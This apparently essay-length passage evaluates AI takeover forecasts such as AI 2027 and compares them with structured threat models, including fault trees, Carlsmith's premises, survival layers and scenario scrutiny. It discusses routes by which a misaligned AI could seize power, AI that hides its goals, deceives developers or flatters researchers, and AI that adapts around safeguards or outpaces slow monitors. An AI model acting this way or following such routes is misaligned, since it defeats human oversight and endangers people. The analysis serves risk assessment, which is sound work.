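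*AI 2027* came close on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Time horizons also kept up with the forecast, growing at 1.04 times the pace of the April model's path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the misdrawn graph on the website.

AI 2027 greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when AI 2027 was published, reached that value in October, after about six months instead of two. People who answered a survey on AI progress also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, expecting 88 per cent by the end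 of 2025 when the real figure was 81, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. The method they chose makes their scenario look less accurate than equal weighting does, and they published the spreadsheet.

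By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the apparent improvement could come from their dropping the older predictions about benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and about computing power, where the story had mostly done well. The story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had matched events closely, but the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", had not. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises getting chips, and the team thought they would probably have heard if that had happened. They judged that their worst numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change.

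### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their forecasts during 2025, then shortened them three times in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The April 2025 row instead uses a superhuman coder, which is slightly more demanding.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
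|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change was based on his judgment of one model and made a large difference by itself, since it removed more than one and a half doublings.

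By August the team preferred a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because the full model also includes AI's effect on the pace of research.

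The evidence about current uplift was very poor. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. With 1.2 in place of 2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027. Kokotajlo drew some confidence from uplift, time horizons and company revenue all leading to similar dates. But he picked the inputs for all three himself, and the team acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

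The largest revision came in November, after METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks there and combined many test results into a single index. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The public version of the report left out the evidence for METR's key conclusion that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change.

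Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. *AI 2027* reaches that level about five months later. Under their own model, then less than three months old, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, not just an automated coder, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent.

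The new forecast depends heavily on METR's two estimates. When METR recalculated the index under other assumptions, it rose at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the true figure is 1.1 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the excess, AI is speeding up progress by only 8 per cent, and reality is well behind the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the team had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, but thought anyone who changed their mind because of METR's report should have done so months earlier.

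### Behind and ahead at once

In August the team thought reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, and in November they thought it was five months ahead of the story. These estimates can both be true because the August figure is an average over many measures since April 2025, while the November figure is the current value of just one of them.

The story also links developments that could happen separately in reality. OpenBrain's revenue and value, the quality of its algorithms and the government's attention all rise together because one group of writers imagined them together. But Anthropic's research, for example, could accelerate while the Chinese government did nothing dramatic and public concern stayed flat in a survey.

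Some of the change came from how the team measured AI's effect on research speed, which had been among the story's worst scores in February. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it wrote the story before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The team's starting estimate had therefore been too high, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. Those estimates relied mostly on surveys and judgment, whereas November's came from test scores inside one company. The jump from far behind to five months ahead probably reflects a real acceleration, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to the change in method.

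In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. This isn't directly comparable to the 1.7 figure, which is for AI progress as a whole and so includes gains from additional computing power. If algorithms contribute half of all progress, as the April model assumed, improving them 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast.

### What 2026 Looks Like

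Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on an earlier story. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* says he correctly predicted models that reason step by step, broad restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but concedes that he got many things wrong. The AI Futures Project says on its website that the story "held up well".

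Most of that praise comes from people who have worked with him. They may well be right, but the story is famous because it predicted well, and people have forgotten most of the 2021 AI stories that predicted badly. Alexander allowed for this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote that the team had no illusions about getting "as lucky as last time".

Kokotajlo has said that he wrote the 2021 story almost entirely from intuition. If so, its success is evidence for his judgment but not for the timelines model, which came later and had to be corrected repeatedly. Its success is also little evidence about takeover, because the story stops at 2026, before AI surpasses humans. He had meant to continue to that point but, as he put it when introducing *AI 2027*, he "chickened out".

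### What the scores leave open

Outsiders have also graded the predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged those for mid-2025 to be about a month late, a more generous verdict than the authors' own. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, is a better model for future graders. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to judge, and it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Kokotajlo and Lifland have been candid about their errors, but they still choose which measures to count, when to drop old ones and how to average the rest.

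Most takeover stories can't be scored because they have no dates. Nobody can work out, for example, whether events are moving at 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *Gradual Disempowerment* or the story of Sable. We therefore can't tell whether *AI 2027* has done better than a typical takeover story, and critics can easily end up faulting its authors for errors that vaguer writers avoided by predicting less.

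Benchmark results may not favour either side of the argument about timing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same results and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because some think the tests are less informative about real work. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. If SWE-bench scores had risen exactly as the story predicted, neither would have had much reason to concede.

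Claims about AI's goals are even harder to grade. Another LessWrong reader complained that the authors could score revenue and benchmarks precisely but had no comparable test of whether a model was aligned. *AI 2027* predicted that early models would flatter researchers and sometimes hide their failures, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say that much of its account of training in 2025 was already true when they published it.

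The story's main claims about takeover concern late 2027 and after. Its two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and one in which humans stay in control, share everything up to the committee's vote on Agent-4. Even if every prediction before the vote came true to the month, both endings would get the same score.

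## How stories compare with structured threat modelling

People have to decide which steps of a takeover to guard against before they know which ending of *AI 2027* will come true. The main alternative to a story is a structured threat model, which lists the conditions for a takeover and the different ways each could arise, sometimes with probabilities. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace developed the best-known methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each a probability.

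### Turning a story into a fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. All the causes joined by an AND gate must occur, while any one is enough if they are joined by an OR gate. An event tree works in the opposite direction, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it as a map of the outcomes that could follow from one starting event. A takeover story is a single path through such a map.

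Take the five-step story in which a government lets an AI run its power stations and weapons factories. It converts into a small fault tree, here with invented numbers:

- An AI takeover happens if all three of these hold (AND):
  - A company builds a capable, misaligned system: 0.3
  - Nobody detects the problem in time: 0.4
  - The system has at least one working route to power (OR):
    - The government hands over power stations and factories, as in the story: 0.2
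    - The system releases an engineered disease, as Sable does: 0.2
    - The system takes over weapons that armies have automated: 0.2

If the three routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the chance that at least one works is 0.488. The probability of a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.488, or about 0.059. The route in the story has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.024, which is less than half the total.

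| Change to the tree | At least one route works | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0.059 |
| Close the story's route | 0.36 | 0.043 |
| Halve the chance of a misaligned system | 0.488 | 0.029 |
| Make the routes fully correlated | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Fully correlated, with one route closed | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Fully correlated, with the chance of a misaligned system halved | 0.2 | 0.012 |

Keeping AI out of the power stations removes about 0.015, roughly a quarter of the total. A reader who knew only the story might expect it to remove the whole 0.024, but in some cases another route would have worked anyway. Halving the chance of a misaligned system halves the total, since every route requires such a system.

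Routes are fully correlated if the same thing determines whether each of them works, such as whether the AI can outwit the people guarding against it. Three such routes are no more dangerous than one, and closing only one of them doesn't reduce the risk.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a much larger tree for one kind of takeover, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it is superintelligent. This takeover requires six conditions: such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the seed AI, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

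Most of these conditions branch further. For example, the seed AI could have a new design, or it could be a copy of a human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan and simulating the result. Several gates have an "other" branch for possibilities that Barrett and Baum hadn't listed. They also connected safeguards, such as review boards that could block funding for risky projects, to the branches those safeguards would affect.

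Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the quantities were highly uncertain. They were also unsure of the tree's structure. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but nobody knew whether developers would need all four or just one, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 0.3 chance of failing. If any one is enough, the overall chance of failure is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Knowing which gate is right would matter much more than having a better estimate of the 0.3.

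Barrett and Baum also seem to have confused an OR gate with an AND gate. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, then explain that the AI has to take off *and* escape containment. The explanation makes more sense, since an AI that never takes off isn't a superintelligence. If the two failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, the overall probability of failure would be 0.75 with the OR gate and 0.25 with the AND gate. A critic would struggle to catch this kind of mistake in a story, because the writer never has to say whether either safeguard would be enough on its own or both are needed.

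### Carlsmith's chain of premises

A chain of premises is simpler because it has only AND gates. The best-known one for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
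| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

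The last premise is about how bad the outcome would be, so the figure closest to the probability of an AI takeover is the 5.4 per cent that excludes it. Carlsmith considered the total a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for that.

Unlike a takeover story, the chain describes almost no events. But Carlsmith gives a reason for each figure, which critics can dispute. For example, he gives a 35 per cent chance that no system does a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his premises, so it can assess the evidence for misaligned goals separately from the evidence for power-seeking.

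The arithmetic of the chain is also easy to update. A reader who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two premises can set both to 100 per cent, which raises the total from 5 to about 10 per cent. But the other figures may need to change too. Carlsmith put the third premise at 40 per cent partly because people might have fifty years to learn how to control AI systems' goals, and that reason largely disappears if the systems arrive within a few years.

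Carlsmith's own update is less helpful. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he didn't say which premises he had changed his mind about, which a chain of premises should make clear.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity might survive. These three philosophers argue that people who dismiss the risk also rely on a view of the future, and should have to defend it. They describe four ways to survive:

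- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive AI. They call these stories, though the stories have no dates or characters and work more like layers of defence. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The chance of destruction is about 66 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of success, and one in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an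 optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these layers to rule out a significant risk.

However, the total depends on the number of layers. A fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance of success would halve the 6.25 per cent to about 3. Cappelen and colleagues mention one candidate, that several misaligned AIs might hold each other in check, but they count it as a special case of oversight. Their total also isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, because it covers the next few thousand years and uses a different definition of catastrophe. It includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to run their own lives, but not AI merely having political control, so an AI takeover could count as survival.

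Structured threat modelling is more useful than detailed stories for choosing safeguards, because different reasons for expecting to survive AI call for different responses. A person who expects a technical plateau can concentrate on AI's less dramatic harms. Someone who puts more hope in oversight should fund better ways to detect and disable misaligned systems. Someone who hopes for alignment has a reason to treat AI systems well, so that they have less reason to compete with people. If a ban is the best hope, it may be important to use AI accidents to win support for one.

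### Classifying threats and listing failures

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton et al., 2022) classifies threat models by the technical cause of the problem and the path from there to catastrophe, but does not estimate their probabilities. Its companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises ten threat models and lists their strengths and weaknesses. Clarke and Martin had earlier sorted takeover stories by different criteria, namely speed, number of systems and type of misalignment.

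The ten threat models can be grouped by cause and by path to harm. The two causes are specification gaming (rewarding the wrong behaviour in training), which is close to outer misalignment, and goal misgeneralisation (learning a different goal although the rewards were right), which is close to inner misalignment. The path is either that a misaligned system seeks power or that harm comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Eight of the ten models follow the power-seeking path, and five of those eight involve both causes.

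The team then asked which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They agreed on one in which a system trained with human feedback acquires a bad goal, hides it and seeks power, while important people fail to understand the warning signs. They kept the description fairly general because more detail would mean a "higher chance of being wrong".

The *Threat Model Literature Review* judged each work by how well it helped researchers choose projects, and found gaps in both arguments and stories. Carlsmith's premises were useful for estimating probabilities and finding disagreements, but it was hard to derive research questions from them because they didn't describe how anyone would build the dangerous systems. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* didn't specify which systems people automate or explain why governments wouldn't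 require humans to make military decisions. A scenario by Cotra was very clear about how a system might come to deceive its developers, but the reviewers thought some of its details were unnecessary, such as the company deploying huge numbers of copies at once.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take a single component and work out how it could fail, why, and with what result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of training meant to align an AI with human wishes. The training fails because it rewards answers that trick the human reviewers. The AI then seems aligned but isn't, and goes on to do serious damage. An extended version of FMEA ranks failures by severity and probability, so a catastrophic failure can come near the top even if it is unlikely.

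In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the idea more loosely, without scores or an estimate of the chance of extinction. They list barriers that would have to fail, including technical alignment, testing, containment, government action and humanity's ability to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. For instance, showing that an AI could do great damage doesn't show that nobody could stop it or that people couldn't rebuild afterwards. They also describe gradual loss of power as a separate sequence, since it may not involve a disaster.

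### Threat models in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks. Jackson and colleagues explain that such frameworks define capability thresholds, and that crossing one triggers safeguards such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. A threshold is based on a simple threat model. To worry about an AI that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, a company must already have some idea of who might make one, what they can't do alone, and how the AI would help.

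In the small fault tree, a capability test would cover only the word "capable" in the first condition. Jackson and colleagues object that such tests show whether an ability exists, but not how likely it is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, or whether the planned safeguards are strong enough. They also consider phrases like "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently. The law doesn't settle whether such tests are enough, because the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for companies to model and estimate their risks by "state of the art" methods but doesn't define those methods.

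Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps in how companies say they control the AI they use internally. They combined the three companies' frameworks with other public documents to describe a generic AI company, then asked who was responsible for each safeguard and how that person would learn that it had failed. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls. They also named an authority who could expand a model's use, but nobody to order a pause or restriction, set the access rules, assess catastrophic risks, or report incidents.

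These are gaps in the public record, and companies may have filled them internally. The study also describes a composite company, so it doesn't show that any particular company has all of them. Still, a storyteller would have to specify who has the authority to pause, which the record leaves out. To write the turning point of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide who would vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

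### Where structured models go wrong

Engineers can look up how often pumps and valves fail. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no comparable data for loss of control over AI. There is also no established way to break it into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what AI systems tend to do are immature. The probabilities in a takeover model are therefore mostly personal judgments, and multiplying them can make the result look more precise than it is. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

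Carlsmith also knew that splitting a claim into many steps can push its probability down. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied to a critic that leaving a claim whole is also risky, since it can hide how many things have to be true.

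Another problem is dependence between conditions that must all hold, which raises the total probability, whereas dependence between the routes in the small tree lowered it. Suppose companies are in a close race half the time. In a race, the chance of a misaligned system is 0.5 and the chance that nobody detects it in time is 0.7. Without a race, both are 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.4, but the chance of both together is (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.18, rather than the 0.12 given by multiplying the averages. This raises the probability of takeover from 0.059 to 0.088. A modeller would avoid the error by estimating the chance that detection fails when a system is misaligned, which is 0.6 rather than 0.4.

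Even that small tree has five figures, and so ten pairs that might be related. A tree with ten figures would have 45 pairs. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence and rarely include a justification. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events with arrows showing which ones affect the probability of others, can represent dependence explicitly. But it needs many more probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes may need a separate one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

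Structured models also tend to treat an adversary like a faulty part. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. An AI that seeks power would respond to safeguards. If a government kept it out of the power stations, it could put more effort into the other two routes. Suppose this raised the chance of each from 0.2 to 0.28. The chance that at least one worked would then be 1 − 0.72², or 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the original three, so closing the first route would have barely reduced the risk. Modellers can include a response like this if they think of it, but an ordinary fault tree doesn't prompt them to. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent two sides that keep reacting to each other.

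Some failures don't involve a faulty part. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to respond to an AI that acts much faster. The monitor may work as designed and still be too late. They recommend methods, used in aviation and other industries, that examine who controls what, what information they receive and how long it takes to arrive. A story with a timeline can reveal the same problem, because its writer has to decide what the AI does during those 30 minutes.

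### Branches that came from stories

A modeller can also leave out a branch entirely. Adding an "other" branch only partly fixes this, because it covers only other ways the event directly above it could happen. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a new kind of seed AI would fit under "other", but Critch's production web would not, because it doesn't need a seed AI. Barrett and Baum deliberately limited the tree to AI that improves itself into a superintelligence, so a reader who took it to cover takeover in general would miss every story in which people gradually hand over power.

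The best documented case of stories filling such a gap is in DeepMind's classification, which has a separate path for catastrophes that come from many interacting systems. Of the ten works reviewed, the only two that follow this path are stories, the production web and the first part of *What failure looks like*. Kenton and colleagues don't say that the stories gave them the idea for the path, and someone who studies financial crises might have suggested it without reading either.

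One of the two examples also depends on how the reviewers read it. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined AI systems seeking power in the first part of his essay as well. Kenton and colleagues analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because many readers understood it that way and partly because that version differed more from the other threat models. Readers of a vague story can find a possibility in it that its author may not have had in mind.

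The classification helped storytellers in return. It showed that nobody in the review had described a catastrophe in which goal misgeneralisation leads to harm through interacting systems, and DeepMind invited people to write one. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025, doesn't fit that description. Its AI systems may do what their owners ask, so its catastrophe requires neither of the technical causes, and the classification would need another column to include it.

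Cappelen and colleagues use a short story to find a connection that their four layers don't show. In 2030 an AI becomes capable of destroying a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity. In their terms, success at oversight has made a cultural plateau less likely.

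The layers can represent this once someone has noticed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban has a 0.7 chance of failing and oversight a 0.5 chance of failing after that, so that both fail with a probability of 0.35. Better safety technology lowers the second figure to 0.4, but by preventing alarming accidents it raises the first to 0.9. The probability that both fail rises slightly, to 0.36. Anyone who estimated the two layers separately would probably have concluded that the technology only reduced the risk. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

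### The methods side by side

The table compares a typical takeover story with the structured methods. The entries are judgments about how people usually apply each method, and a careful author can do better than the table indicates.

| Method | Coverage of alternatives | Explicit probabilities | Interaction between actors over time | Ease of criticism | Ease of updating | Guidance on safeguards |
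|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover story | One or two paths | Rare | Good | Easy to find a doubtful event, hard to tell if it matters | Hard, since one change can affect everything after it | Shows how a safeguard could fail, but not how much it is worth |
| Fault tree | Good within its scope | Optional | Poor | Easy, if the gates are clear | Easy for numbers, harder for gates | Good, since it shows what each safeguard would remove |
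| Chain of premises | One broad route | Yes | Only in the reasons for each figure | Easy | Easy, if the author updates every premise | General |
| Classification of threat models | Good for published ideas | No | Poor | Fairly easy | Easy to add new cases | Points to causes that need research |
| Survival stories | Broad, but sensitive to the number of layers | Yes | Poor unless someone looks for links between layers | Easy | Easy | Good for choosing a broad strategy |
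| Failure-mode analysis | Good for single components | Sometimes, as rankings | Poor | Easy | Easy | Good for single components |

Stories are best at showing how actors interact, which most structured methods do poorly. They are worst at covering the range of possible scenarios and estimating probabilities, so they are a poor guide to dividing a budget between safeguards. It is less clear whether stories or structured methods are easier to criticise. A premise such as "some systems will seek power in high-impact ways" can be hard to criticise because, as Carlsmith admits, two people may understand it differently. An example of what would count might help them more than a more precise probability estimate.

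Risk specialists often treat scenarios and structured models as complementary. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett review ten techniques from other industries and recommend scenario analysis for finding risks that other techniques can then analyse. They think fault trees and event trees may be too simple to provide much insight on their own, because catastrophic risks from AI also involve economics and politics. They also encourage companies to try cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how events affect each other's probability, as experts did at Battelle.

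Jackson and colleagues similarly want modellers to build scenarios first and then estimate the probability and harm of each step. They complain that people often do these separately, so the estimates cover whatever there is data on and the scenarios have no numbers. Several of them develop quantitative risk models, which may make them optimistic about the approach, but they are frank about its faults.

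A storyteller and a modeller could work together on the assumptions that a takeover story depends on. The modeller would turn each assumption into a condition in a fault tree and add branches for anything else that could have the same effect. The storyteller would then write out how people and AI systems might respond if one branch were blocked, and the modeller would revise the probabilities of the others. In the small tree, keeping AI out of the power stations could remove a quarter of the risk or almost none of it, depending on those revised probabilities.

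## Using scenarios to test plans and prepare for several futures

Writing out how people and AI systems would respond can test a whole policy as well as a single safeguard. The AI Futures Project named this practice "scenario scrutiny" in October 2025, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a weakness that the abstract argument for it hid.

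While writing, the group keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. For example, if a country in the story could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a treaty, the writer must either let it break the treaty or explain why it doesn't.

### Weaknesses that a story can expose

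Writing a story in which a proposal is carried out can show that it has little content or depends on a bad analogy. Anyone who tries to describe the first year of "democratic, multinational development" of AI has to decide who votes, and on what. Proposals to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI draw on how governments responded to earlier waves of automation. But in a story where AI does all office work, the retrained workers move into manual jobs while AI researchers start improving robots, and the writer has to decide how long those jobs last.

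A plan can also name a goal without saying what to do after reaching it. Gwern asked people who want America to beat China to advanced AI what they would do next. China might respond with a crash programme and catch up in a year. In the meantime, America would have millions of AIs. It could use them to sabotage the Chinese programme, or it could sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth. The goal of winning the race doesn't help anyone choose between these options.

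The group's best example is an inconsistency it found while writing a scenario in which America and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. When the writers reached the pause, they realised that each country would need to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology to do this did not exist. They went back and added an emergency programme to develop it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. An abstract case for a pause might have listed verification as a requirement, but by putting the events in order, the writers saw that the work had to start well before the pause, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

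A policy may also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. A law that made AI companies liable for the damage they cause might have prevented some reckless product launches earlier, but it would do little to settle that decision. A supporter could answer that liability is meant for misuse by criminals, since the courts would still exist afterward to make companies pay. The group accepts this answer and suggests that people with a modest proposal write the story in which it makes a difference, then ask how far they had to depart from their own expectations to write it.

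Passing the test proves little. The group compares the test to bidding on a construction contract, where a client can reasonably require a blueprint from every bidder without hiring everyone who submits one. Failing is more informative, though a writer may fail for lack of imagination. The question about equilibrium also works less well for leaders who act on pride or impulse, an objection one reader of the post raised using Donald Trump's tariffs as an example.

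The group acknowledges four drawbacks to detailed stories. Readers can get stuck on trivia because a story doesn't show which details matter or how confident the writer is in each. Busy officials may struggle to find time for a story, which takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing concretely may make writers more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk may be that writers anchor on one scenario, since even their best guess about the future may be unlikely, and the simulation heuristic can make it seem likelier than it is.

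### A plan written as a story

The scenario with the pause became AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". The launch post, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

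Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. America makes only good decisions, because the authors decided that it would. Everyone else follows their own interests, and tries to thwart America when that pays. The story therefore tests what would happen if America tried the plan, not whether America would try it. The main steps are:

1. AI improves steadily through 2027 and 2028 and becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election.
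2. In 2029 the president offers China a deal to slow down. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.
3. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and put them in data centres that the other side can inspect.
4. AI companies publish their research, so that dozens of others can catch up. Each country regulates its own companies.
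5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs, under heavy guard, work on alignment. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a generous dividend.
6. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

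If America or China breaks the deal, the other destroys its data centres. To make this possible without a world war, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its new ones in Canada. The scenario calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo has kept revising the plan since it came out. He told 80,000 Hours that a deal could begin without new verification technology, because inspectors could check in person that the chips in data centres were switched off. That would be very expensive, since the chips couldn't serve customers either. A crash programme to build better verification technology might take 6 to 18 months. The technology had looked indispensable in 2025, but now it looked like a way to save money. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

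He also wishes the story had America regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. China would take the offer more seriously, and America would not have to wait for the negotiations. His median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the deal in the story starts in 2029. He worried that a company might make a breakthrough while the two countries were still negotiating.

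### Would the deal hold?

The deal restrains new algorithms much more than it restrains chips, so the world's computing power keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Computing power in the story grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks (365 ÷ 5² days) if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours (365 ÷ 5⁴ days) if it collapsed in 2040.

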